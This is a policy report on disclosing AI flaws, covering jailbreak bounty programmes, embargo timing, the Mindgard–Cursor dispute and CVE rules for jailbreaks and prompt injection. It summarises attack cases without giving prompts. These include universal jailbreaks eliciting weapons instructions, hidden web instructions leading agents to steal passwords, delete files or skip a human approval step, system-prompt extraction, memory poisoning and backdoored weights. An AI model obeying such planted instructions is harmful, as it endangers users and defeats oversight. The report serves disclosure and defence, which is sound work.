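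| Anthropic | Public bounty with a safe harbour | Private, paid programme for biological and similar weapons, with an NDA; open, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5; email for the rest |
| Google | Bounty for security flaws | Excluded; users can send feedback from inside the product |
| Meta | Programme limited to traditional security issues | Excluded |
| SpaceXAI | Bounty for traditional security issues | Excluded; an email address for model safety issues |

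OpenAI opened its public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. The program covers hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude or get it to repeat what a search engine would find. OpenAI may still reward an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix.

OpenAI's biological programme has different terms. In *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, OpenAI (2026) announced that a temporary competition would become a permanent private programme and that the top reward would double to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes the earlier competition, in which entrants had to find one prompt that would make a fresh chat answer five biosafety questions without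 triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed could receive the full $25,000. Anyone who came second with a different technique was still bound to secrecy but could receive only a smaller, discretionary award.

Anthropic offers rewards for flaws in its infrastructure and code under the terms of its public bounty, dated May 2026, and asks people there to email jailbreaks to a dedicated address. An older page, *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), gives a different address for jailbreaks. Until the company removes one of them, a careful finder should write to both.

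Safe harbour is less certain for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it alone decides who has done so. The policy also excludes jailbreaks, so it's unclear whether the promise protects someone who reports one by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to obtain harmful output breaks developers' usage policies. OpenAI's announcements of its safety and biological programmes contain no safe-harbour promise, so researchers would need to check the terms they accept on joining.

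In the 264-company study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the other policies. This is encouraging for people who report data leaks, but it is much weaker evidence that jailbreak researchers are safe, because most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them.

Anthropic offers legal protection only to finders whose reports are unconditional and free of threats. A finder who writes "pay me or I publish" fails this test. A planned publication date should be acceptable, since the company's 2025 policy asks finders to include any plans to publish. A finder is safer stating the date as a plan and not making the report depend on Anthropic's response.

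### Anthropic's open and closed programmes

Anthropic handles reports of cyber and biological jailbreaks in opposite ways. It announced its programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in July 2026, in the post that contained its draft severity scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA, can tell other affected developers, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay people who submit jailbreaks.

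Anthropic's programme for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks pays participants. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a round that offered up to $25,000, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a later campaign that offered $35,000. But participants may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has fixed it.

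Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic urgently needed to show that it handled cyber reports well, and nothing comparable had happened in biology. The timing fits this explanation, but safety is also a reason to treat the two subjects differently. Defenders can repair a software flaw once they know about it, but they have no comparable way to protect people from a biological weapon once its recipe is published.

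That reason justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not permanently hiding that a jailbreak existed, how long the repair took or whether other models had the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that covers only harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and tell governments and other affected developers in the meantime.

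### Google's case against jailbreak bounties

Google excludes jailbreaks partly because it thinks they need long-term research. Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from its policy: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

The point about sessions makes sense for a bounty meant to protect Google's customers from one another, but it fails for dangerous information, because a weapon can harm people outside the session. The point about prevention is stronger, since a company can't promise a fix that nobody knows how to make. But if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, a report is valuable even without a complete fix.

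OpenAI's behaviour also weakens Google's argument. Piao and colleagues quote an OpenAI policy that excluded model safety issues because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". But OpenAI now pays for universal biological jailbreaks, so it evidently finds them useful.

Google could accept reports of jailbreaks without paying for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried its existing feedback tools, which let a user give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form about illegal content. The thumbs-down produced no acknowledgement, and the form warns that Google may take no action. Neither has room to explain a technique that works on many requests. A monitored address with secure file transfer would solve these problems without committing Google to a reward or a deadline.

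A reporting address is useful only if somebody reads the messages. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, though one case can't show how SpaceXAI treats reports in general. A researcher who gets only an automated reply has no obvious next step. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, have had to approach personal contacts to get attention for their findings.

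### How long to wait

An embargo on an ordinary software flaw can end when users can install the patch. If the developer can only make a jailbreak less reliable, there is no complete fix to wait for, so the finder and the developer have to agree on another end point. They could choose a fixed date or a measurable result, such as the reported prompts working on fewer than one in 100 attempts. The result is a better sign that users are safer, but a developer that runs the tests itself can delay publication indefinitely. They can prevent this by agreeing to publish on the fixed date or when the result is reached, whichever comes first.

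A long wait is risky because attackers may discover the flaw independently. If they have a 1% chance of finding it each day, they have a 45% chance of finding it within 60 days and an 88% chance within seven months. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the chances are about 6% and 19%. These daily rates are invented, but they show why a long embargo makes more sense for a technique that took experts months to develop than for one that an ordinary user might find by accident.

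Agreeing on a publication date is harder when several developers' models share the weakness. Suppose a jailbreak works on four models. One developer blocks it in ten days, another needs 40, a third never replies, and the fourth has released an open-weight model that nobody can patch centrally. Publishing a working prompt on day ten would expose the other three models, and waiting for everyone would mean never publishing. The finder can instead notify all the developers at once, give them the same deadline, and publish a description without the working prompt when the deadline passes.

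Developers' terms can restrict when researchers publish. Anthropic's public bounty asks researchers not to disclose even the existence of a vulnerability until they have the company's written confirmation. The bounty sets no deadline of its own for that confirmation, though it refers researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. If a vulnerability affected two developers with such terms, the slower one would determine when the researcher could publish.

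Anthropic allows itself more flexibility when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* permits a shorter wait before publishing if the details are already public or would help defenders stop an attack, and a longer one if the patch is unusually hard to deploy. People who report flaws to Anthropic could reasonably ask for similar conditions.

### Transluce's rule

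Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses one procedure for security vulnerabilities and another for behavioural flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) is a useful model for other evaluators.

A security vulnerability has to be reproducible and widely seen as undesirable. It must also give malicious actors meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and a specific fix must be feasible. Transluce generally tells the developer first. For a public system, it generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem.

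For behavioural flaws such as deception, hate speech and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or just keep people from choosing a safer product.

Applied to four invented findings, the policy would probably lead to these decisions:

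| Finding | Category | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant sends private files to an outsider | Security vulnerability | Tell the developer and publish within 60 days |
| A universal jailbreak gives weapons help on several hosted models | Security vulnerability | Tell every affected developer, then publish without the dangerous details |
| The same jailbreak works on an open-weight model | Unclear, because no central fix is feasible | Withhold details that would mainly help attackers |
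| A chatbot encourages users' delusions | Behavioural flaw | Possibly publish at once, so that users can avoid it |

Transluce's policy is slightly inconsistent about universal jailbreaks. It lists them as security vulnerabilities, but a strict reading of "fix" could exclude them because developers can rarely stop every variation. The policy works better if "fix" means blocking the reported technique.

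One debatable exception lets Transluce give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to adopt a safe harbour and protects Transluce's staff. But if Transluce published an unrepaired flaw, the users of a company without a safe harbour would bear the risk.

NDAs can also override the policy. When Transluce signs one to get special access to a model, it promises to follow only the spirit of the policy, and only as far as the agreement allows. Readers of its reports should therefore check whether it tested a public product or had special access.

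### Whom else to tell and how much to publish

If a technique might work on other models, their developers need to know. Anthropic encourages researchers to send separate reports to each affected company, and promises never to restrict reports about similar flaws in other companies' services. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the NDA for OpenAI's biological programme covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and they consider it unclear whether a participant may tell another developer about a shared weakness. Before signing such an NDA, a researcher who already has a technique that works on several models should get written permission to notify the other developers.

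Governments may also need to know, especially if the jailbreak gives serious help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The developer should receive the same evidence at the same time. Anthropic says this did not happen in the Fable 5 dispute.

A public report on a severe jailbreak can omit the prompts and still include the result of a later test of the fix. Transluce may withhold some attack prompts even when it publishes others. If a developer blocked only the published prompts, testing with the withheld ones would show that the underlying weakness remained.

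Researchers can usually publish more detail about ordinary software flaws after a patch, because defenders need the details to check their systems. Publishing before a patch is much harder to justify, but a security company decided to do so in July 2026.

### Mindgard and Cursor

Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems. In December 2025 it found that Cursor's code editor on Windows could run an attacker's program as soon as a developer opened a project the attacker had prepared. The editor did not warn the developer or ask for permission. An ordinary embargo was suitable because the flaw involved no jailbreak or prompt injection and Cursor could fix it completely.

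Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* includes a timeline, which this table combines with later records.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and emails Cursor's published security address |
| 13 January 2026 | Still without a reply, Mindgard asks for a contact on LinkedIn |
| 15 January | Cursor's security chief blames a failed automation and invites Mindgard to a private bounty on HackerOne |
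| 16 January | The bounty closes the report as out of scope, then reopens it after Mindgard objects and HackerOne reproduces the flaw |
| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has received the report |
| 16 February to 1 April | Mindgard asks for updates three times and contacts the security chief, but gets no answer from Cursor |
| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
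| 14 July | Mindgard publishes full details |
| 17 July | A CVE record appears |
| August | Cursor announces a fix and names a safe version |

Mindgard published 211 days after its first email and 175 days after HackerOne confirmed delivery. Under Transluce's 60-day limit, it could have published on 13 February, or on 21 March if the limit is counted from the confirmed delivery. Mindgard's post inconsistently puts the number of versions Cursor released in the meantime at "more than 70" and "197+", but by either figure Cursor had many chances to include a fix.

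In Cursor's first public response, a spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading that the company was addressing the flaw and would reply to Mindgard, according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*.

In a fuller defence, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor said it had decided that the report was outside its bounty's scope because customers are responsible for the code and other material they bring into the editor. It considered the practical risk limited because the attack worked only on Windows and only if the user opened a project that already contained the malicious program. Customers who handle untrusted code could turn on a setting called Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode. Cursor also admitted that it had not replied to Mindgard promptly.

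Mindgard replies in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that programmers open unfamiliar projects every day and expect to read the code without running it. It also points out that Workspace Trust was off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people buy Cursor to use. The same kind of flaw had been fixed in other programming tools and given CVE identifiers.

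Mindgard has the better argument. Users can share responsibility for a risk only if the software lets them see it and make a choice. Under Anthropic's bounty terms, users of its programming agent, Claude Code, are responsible if they use a mode that edits files without asking and other software then runs those files. But those users have turned the mode on, while Cursor's users got the dangerous behaviour by default. Customers may also need a repair even when a flaw falls outside a bounty's scope, because the scope determines only whether the finder gets paid.

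Cursor was right that an attack had preconditions. Mindgard calls the flaw "zero-click", but the CVSS 3.1 assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) lists user interaction as required. The flaw's severity scores are still High, at 8.8 in that assessment and 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 in *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

It is unclear exactly when users became safe. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer cites press reports that Cursor addressed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Mindgard wrote that the flaw was still present in the latest version it tested. Both could be true if Mindgard tested an earlier version. Cursor's reply in the thread confirms that it changed the code itself, and its August update tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

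The timing suggests that pressure helped, since months of private messages had produced no visible progress, but it doesn't prove that publishing the details was necessary. If the fix was ready on 13 July, Mindgard's June warning to HackerOne may have been enough, or Cursor may have been working on a repair without telling anyone. Cursor could probably have avoided the problem by sending one message with an expected date for the fix.

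Publication also had drawbacks. Attackers got full instructions before Cursor had told its users which version was safe, although Mindgard did give users ways to protect themselves. The forum customer's security team stopped using Cursor because it couldn't find an official statement to check the news coverage against.

Mindgard could have published only a warning at first, but the flaw was so simple that a useful warning could have revealed it. Mindgard could also have asked CERT/CC to intervene. Its timeline records no such request, so we don't know whether an independent coordinator would have got an answer sooner.

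### Proposals for shared reporting

A coordinator is even more useful when several developers' systems share a weakness. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Appel and others, 2025), which introduced the standard flaw report, also calls for a legal safe harbour and a centre that would pass reports to everyone affected.

A safe harbour is the easiest part for a developer to adopt. The developer would have to rewrite its terms to cover jailbreak research, pay staff to tell researchers from impostors, and give up some power to sue. Each company can do this without its competitors' agreement, but its promise can't bind prosecutors or other companies. About 32 of the 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws in 2025 had some safe harbour, but few policies accepted jailbreaks.

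The coordination centre would need permanent staff, secure systems and people who understand the models. Developers would have to accept its reports and agree on embargoes, and companies that build products on their models would also need to take part. Piao and colleagues note that a flaw in an AI application may come from a model that the application's maker doesn't control. They recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose which model they use, so that researchers can contact the developer themselves.

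FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool that researchers from six universities released in July 2026, provides part of this system without creating a new institution. It can send submissions directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. CERT/CC has long experience with software vendors, which could help a researcher who has received only an automated reply.

Even when the software is free, someone has to pay for checking each report, removing duplicates and finding the right person at each developer. CERT/CC would probably need outside specialists to assess a biological jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to engage.

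Their own, more ambitious proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, check who the submitters are, and grade every jailbreak by one public set of criteria. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers publish with credit, pay them from a fund the developers provide, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long repairs take.

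With the clearinghouse, Barton-Cooper could have sent one report about the SpaceXAI model to an organisation that was obliged to read it. A participant in OpenAI's programme wouldn't have to wonder whether an NDA allowed them to warn Anthropic. The clearinghouse's statistics would let outsiders compare how quickly developers respond, which they can't do while each company controls its own records.

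The clearinghouse would also be the most expensive option, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no budget. It would need experts in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, money for rewards, and unusually good security, because a collection of working jailbreaks for every major model would be an obvious target for thieves. Competing developers would have to agree on the grading criteria, the length of embargoes and how to split the cost. Governments would have to agree on which agencies receive reports and what they may do with them. Since developers would fund the clearinghouse, it would need rules to stop them from influencing grades or delaying publication.

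No such clearinghouse appears to exist as of early December 2026. The nearest arrangement among developers is an information-sharing agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The agreement could spread a warning quickly, but it gives outside researchers nowhere to send one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish figures on how much they use the agreement.

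Individual companies have made some of the smaller changes the two authors recommend. OpenAI's biological programme now runs continuously, whereas the earlier competition ended after about three months. Participants in the current programme still sign an NDA. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks without an NDA and has published draft grading criteria, but it has not opened a similar programme for biological jailbreaks.

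## Deciding whether a finding should get a CVE identifier

The Cursor flaw had a CVE identifier three days after Mindgard published its findings, but most jailbreaks of hosted models never get one. An identifier only gives a flaw a shared name, so a flaw can have one without being dangerous.

### The current CNA rules

The CVE Program's current rules for CNAs took effect on 25 August 2026. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition also includes a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". This second part could cover jailbreaks if a developer's ban on weapons instructions counts as a security policy. However, the rules' main examples of security impact are an attacker gaining access and a target becoming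 less available, and a jailbreak usually causes neither.

A rule that the CVE Program reworded in August also makes it harder for jailbreaks to get CVE identifiers. Under the rule, a CNA should not treat getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Antivirus software is an example, because some malware will always get past it. The classifiers that screen prompts work in much the same way, and a model's trained refusals arguably do too.

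The programme's glossary defines what a product is, and in practice the rules set few requirements. A record must name at least one affected product, using details such as its supplier, version or date, and CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available. A commercial model can meet these conditions.

A flaw in a hosted service can get a CVE identifier even though users can't patch it. CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists. If every affected product is fully hosted, the record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". The rules recommend an identifier when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when anyone besides the supplier has to act or assess a risk. For example, a company whose assistant may have leaked its files has a risk to assess, even if it has nothing to install.

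The supplier usually decides first, if it is a CNA. If the flaw is public and the supplier refuses to assign an identifier, has said in advance that it won't, or doesn't respond for 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must get another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. But if the flaw is still private and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to start a formal dispute. This gives finders a small incentive to publish early, which works against coordinated disclosure.

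A supplier can also lose its right of first refusal because of its own terms. Since August, each CNA has had to offer a way to request identifiers without terms that restrict assigning or publishing them. A developer that accepted requests only through a bounty programme with a strict NDA would probably not meet this requirement.

A CNA that can't clearly decide whether to assign an identifier should assign one. Anyone may dispute a CNA's decision, and a contested record can stay on the list with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. In October 2025, members of the CVE Board (2025), which approves the rules, discussed records that stay disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision, while others preferred to show both sides and let users judge.

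AI companies may soon make more of these decisions. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* offers leading developers a role in assigning identifiers to flaws that their AI systems discover in other suppliers' products. A participant may not assign an identifier if the product's supplier is a CNA, including when that supplier is a rival.

### NVIDIA's case for leaving models out

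In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the chipmaker NVIDIA argues that models themselves should almost never have CVEs. It describes a model as a file of numbers that a framework loads and an application uses. It sorts proposed model CVEs into faults in the surrounding software, supply-chain problems such as tampered files, and statistical behaviours such as memorising training data. NVIDIA thinks CVEs suit the software faults and other methods should handle the rest.

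NVIDIA compares hostile prompts with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries to extract a database's contents one bit at a time. The database answers each query as designed, and the application is at fault for letting the attacker send them. Similarly, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is applying its parameters as trained, and the application has failed to control access or detect the prompt.

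Anyone proposing a CVE for a model should ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, because nearly every model is vulnerable to the same families of attack.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned training data. An attacker might train an image classifier to mislabel any picture that contains a hidden trigger. The resulting weights are a specific file that people can identify and stop using, so a CVE could help. However, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models come from would often work better.

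The argument is persuasive for agent exploits, where the application's developer can remove or restrict a dangerous tool. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) offers some support. It examined GitHub's security advisories for packages built around language models and found mostly familiar faults, such as code injection and unsafe handling of stored data, and no weakness specific to language models. However, advisories about software packages were unlikely to reveal much about model weights.

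NVIDIA's first question does not always settle whether a finding qualifies for a CVE identifier. A model that answers a question its developer trained it to refuse has failed at part of its intended function. NVIDIA also summarises the CVE definition as a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and leaves out the part about security policies. A product that works as designed can still qualify. Under the CVE rules, a CNA may treat an old cryptographic algorithm as vulnerable once faster computers can break it, even though the algorithm still performs the same calculation.

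The second question has a close parallel in the CVE rules on shared components. When several products are vulnerable because of how they use another product, each gets its own identifier if that other product can be used securely, and they all share one if it can't. NVIDIA's position depends on applications being able to use models securely. They usually can if they give up dangerous tools or untrusted text, but an email assistant that has to read strangers' messages and send replies can't easily give up either.

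### Shared names and unrecorded fixes

In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller describes the problems defenders face without CVE identifiers. Findings are scattered across blogs and separate advisories, suppliers use different labels for the same problem, and scanners have no standard identifier to search for. The problem is real, although Keller works for Zafran, which sells software for prioritising vulnerabilities and would benefit from a tidier list.

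A flaw in Context7, a service that supplies documentation to AI coding agents, was public for 166 days before it had a CVE record. A researcher at Noma Security found that an attacker could plant instructions that made a connected agent steal passwords and delete files. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* dates the public disclosure to 5 March 2026 and the CVE record to 18 August. Until then, a scanner that relied on the CVE list could not have warned anyone about the flaw.

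A vendor may also reject a report and then quietly fix the flaw, as *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) acknowledges. The finder then can't show that the report was right, customers don't learn that they were exposed, and engineers who later reintroduce the flaw have no public record to test against. Companies have reason to prefer quiet fixes. Participants in a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) felt that the amount of attention AI flaws attract discourages disclosure.

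These are good arguments for a public record, but not necessarily for a CVE record. A jailbreak may have no fixed version to list. There is also no obvious way to count jailbreaks, because the CVE rules separate flaws by whether a supplier could fix each one independently. A developer that trains a model to resist 500 similar prompts may block 450 of them, and the rules don't make clear whether the 500 prompts were one vulnerability, two or 500.

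CNAs are also short of time. At a July forum on flaws discovered with AI, participants reported sharply rising workloads, duplicate reports and false positives (CVE Program, 2026). Adding every jailbreak variation to the same queue would delay the records that administrators can act on. NVIDIA is therefore mostly right about what belongs on the CVE list, but the findings left off it still need names, as Keller argues.

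### OpenAI and Microsoft treat hosted flaws differently

On 20 November, OpenAI (2025) published its policy for assigning CVE identifiers as the CNA for its own products. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, which have separate reporting channels. OpenAI generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes, but not to server-side issues. A flaw also has to be exploitable and important, which rules out misconfigurations and fixes that only add a layer of defence.

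OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks fits the CVE rules, but its treatment of server-side flaws is harder to defend. A fault that shows one ChatGPT user another user's data breaches confidentiality, and a CNA may not refuse an identifier solely because the product runs in the cloud. OpenAI could answer that assignment is a recommendation and that "generally" leaves room for exceptions. Even so, a leak like the one Uzonyi reported, which OpenAI rated critical, would normally get no CVE under this policy.

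OpenAI may not have the final say on whether a flaw gets a CVE identifier. It has documented in advance that it won't assign certain identifiers, which meets one of the conditions for passing a public flaw to a Root. The Root could still agree with OpenAI, particularly about a jailbreak.

Microsoft assigns CVEs to some flaws in its hosted assistants, including EchoLeak, which it fixed on its own servers. According to CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain*, Microsoft also assigned CVE-2026-42824 to an attack that the security company Varonis discovered. The attack combined three weaknesses, each fairly minor alone, to steal data through Copilot. Microsoft gave the whole chain one identifier, although the rules recommend separate identifiers for flaws that a supplier can fix independently.

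Users may also need to act after a server-side fix. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes another Varonis finding, CoSnitch, in which a malicious web page could plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory. Varonis warned that these instructions would remain after a password change. Users might need to delete them even after Microsoft had blocked new ones, and a CVE identifier would give administrators a way to find advice on deleting them.

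### The CVE AI Working Group's draft

The CVE Program set up an AI Working Group in August 2024 to clarify which findings qualify. According to the CVE Board's minutes, by January 2025 the group was drafting a document to guide CNAs once members agreed on it. In October it showed the CVE Board a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. The playbook covered prompt injection, as well as deserialization bugs, which can let a malicious model file run code when a program loads it. Like NVIDIA, the group thought that most problems arise in applications rather than models.

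Keller reports an early conclusion of the group that a prompt injection should generally not receive a CVE if it only gets past a detector, but can if it exposes personal data or hidden functionality. Under this approach, the decision depends on what the attacker obtained rather than how they worded the prompt.

The guidance is not final, as far as public documents show. In October 2025 the Board was still asking for clearer criteria and discussing whether to publish a white paper or a blog post. No finished playbook appears to have come out by early December 2026. The August revision of the rule on imperfect detection is consistent with the group's distinction, but the revision history does not mention the group.

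The AI agent in MoviePilot, an open-source media program, had a list of commands it should not run. Hidden instructions in a web page could get the agent past that list and give an attacker control of the owner's computer. Bypassing the list by itself might have counted only as evading an imperfect filter, but control of the computer is clearly a security breach, and VulnCheck assigned the flaw a CVE in October 2026.

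Other recent records are harder to classify. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on a tool for auditing AI agents, lists CVE-2026-10176, in which an attacker supplies a coding standard that leads an agent to write insecure database code. The resulting program is unsafe, but nobody has lost any data at that point. In CVE-2026-81833, an agent retrieves code that contains malicious comments. The paper describes the affected security property as the separation of retrieved content from trusted instructions, which no language model provides reliably. If the lack of that separation were enough for a CVE, almost every agent that reads outside text would qualify.

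### Five findings under the rules

| Finding | How the rules apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak makes a hosted model answer a forbidden question | The user beats an imperfect safeguard but gains no access to anyone's data or systems | No identifier |
| An outsider's hidden instructions make a hosted assistant leak a user's files | The attack breaches confidentiality, and hosting is no bar | Eligible, with the hosted-service tag, but the supplier may decline |
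| A similar flaw in installed software, GitLab's CVE-2024-3303 | An attacker could use prompt injection to read a private issue | GitLab assigned an identifier |
| CVE-2026-78379 in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools | A crafted prompt could avoid the step where a person approves code before it runs | Amazon assigned an identifier |
| A weight file contains a deliberate backdoor | A CNA may count a product that someone has modified to become malicious | Depends on the CNA's judgement |

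The hosted leak and the GitLab flaw can do equal harm, but the affected customers need different information. Many GitLab customers install the software themselves, so they need to know the first safe versions, which are 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 according to GCVE's copy of the record. Customers of a hosted assistant need to know the dates on which it was vulnerable.

Amazon's flaw is the easiest to judge because an approval step, unlike an imperfect detector, is supposed to stop code from running until a person agrees, whatever the model writes. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5, and every developer who uses the library can learn from the identifier that they need to update.

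Whether backdoored weights qualify for a CVE identifier depends partly on how the file became malicious. If an attacker tampers with a respected model and distributes the altered copy, the file is a compromised product and a CNA may assign an identifier. If the attacker built the model as malware from the start, it more closely resembles general-purpose malicious code, which CNAs must not treat as a vulnerability. CNAs also must not assign CVEs to flaws that researchers deliberately create for study. A useful record would include the file's checksum, because a tampered copy can have the same name as the original.

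Older CVEs are unreliable precedents for these decisions. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* found only one entry about a machine learning model in the US National Vulnerability Database as of September 2022. It concerned Proofpoint's spam filter, which attackers could evade by first copying its model. Spam filters are inherently imperfect, so to assign a CVE today, a CNA would need to identify a specific flaw in Proofpoint's implementation. Rule changes don't apply retroactively, so the old identifier remains valid even if it wouldn't be assigned today.

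### The dispute over Microsoft Copilot

In early 2026 John Russell, a security engineer, said he had found four vulnerabilities in Copilot. According to the technology company TecnetOne, two used direct and indirect prompt injection to reveal Copilot's system prompt. A third bypassed file-type restrictions by encoding a forbidden file as text, and the fourth ran commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. The blog HackingPassion quotes Microsoft as saying that the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

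Microsoft reasoned that the attacks affected only the user's own session, crossed no defined security boundary and gave nobody unauthorised data or extra privileges. Its bounty terms typically rule out payment for such findings too.

Microsoft's decision fits the CVE rules, based on the published facts. According to TecnetOne, OWASP's position is that a revealed system prompt is a security problem if it contains secrets or enforces access controls. Running commands in an isolated environment becomes a breach if the commands escape that environment or reach another customer's data. The file restriction is more debatable because its importance depends on what Microsoft meant it to protect. CNAs don't always apply such distinctions strictly. VulnCheck, for example, assigned an identifier to the system-prompt leak in OpsTree REMS.

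Indirect injection deserved the closest look because the instructions come from someone other than the user. A stranger's document that makes Copilot show its system prompt to the reader does little harm, but if the same method could send the reader's files to the stranger, Microsoft would have another vulnerability like EchoLeak. Evidence that files could be stolen this way would have helped Russell's case more than three additional ways of showing that Copilot's restrictions were weak.

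Russell also reported that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. That is a reasonable objection to calling the behaviour an unavoidable limitation of language models, but it doesn't show that the behaviour harmed anyone's security. Interpreting the comparison also requires knowing the model version and the number of attempts. HackingPassion notes that on 7 January Microsoft turned on Claude models by default in Copilot for most business customers, so the two product names do not necessarily refer to different models.

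### What CWE-1427 covers

CWE-1427 is the entry for prompt injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of weakness types. It applies when a product builds a prompt from outside data in a way that causes the model to fail to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. MITRE received the submission in June 2024, according to GCVE, and the CWE project's AI working group contributed feedback.

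The definition places the mistake in the product that builds the prompt, which fits NVIDIA's position. No arrangement of the prompt fully separates instructions from data, so the definition is optimistic in implying that a better-built prompt would solve the problem. MITRE notes that the effect on integrity and access control depends on how the application uses the model.

CWE-1427 is an unreliable way to count prompt injections. Amazon filed its consent bypass under it, although the faulty approval step could be repaired without changing how the model reads prompts. Many other relevant flaws are filed under older categories. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that four general types of injection accounted for 65.9% of the flaws it studied, all of which involved a model in the vulnerable chain of events. It concludes that CWE categories can't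 fully show what the model contributed. A CVE record should therefore describe in words where the untrusted text entered, what the model did with it and which control failed.

### How many CVEs concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) analysed about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. A group of AI agents classified each record as unrelated to AI, a traditional flaw in the AI supply chain, or an adversarial attack on AI. The agents used an actor-critic design, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system then matched the adversarial records to NIST's categories of attack.

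| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial attacks on AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the rounded percentages. About two-thirds of the AI-related records concern ordinary flaws in the software around models. Adversarial attacks began to appear more often in 2024, but some of NIST's categories still have few records.

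Small errors by the classifier could change the adversarial count considerably. If it wrongly labeled 0.1% of the roughly 126,000 unrelated records as adversarial, it would add about 126 false cases, nearly a fifth of the total. Short CVE descriptions make such errors more likely because they may not mention whether a model was involved. Maugeri recommends also using full advisories and other linked sources.

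The study also covers only flaws that have CVE records. Most jailbreaks, and many flaws that suppliers fix on their own servers, don't have one. The low share of adversarial records therefore partly reflects CNAs' assignment policies, and doesn't show that attacks on models are rare.

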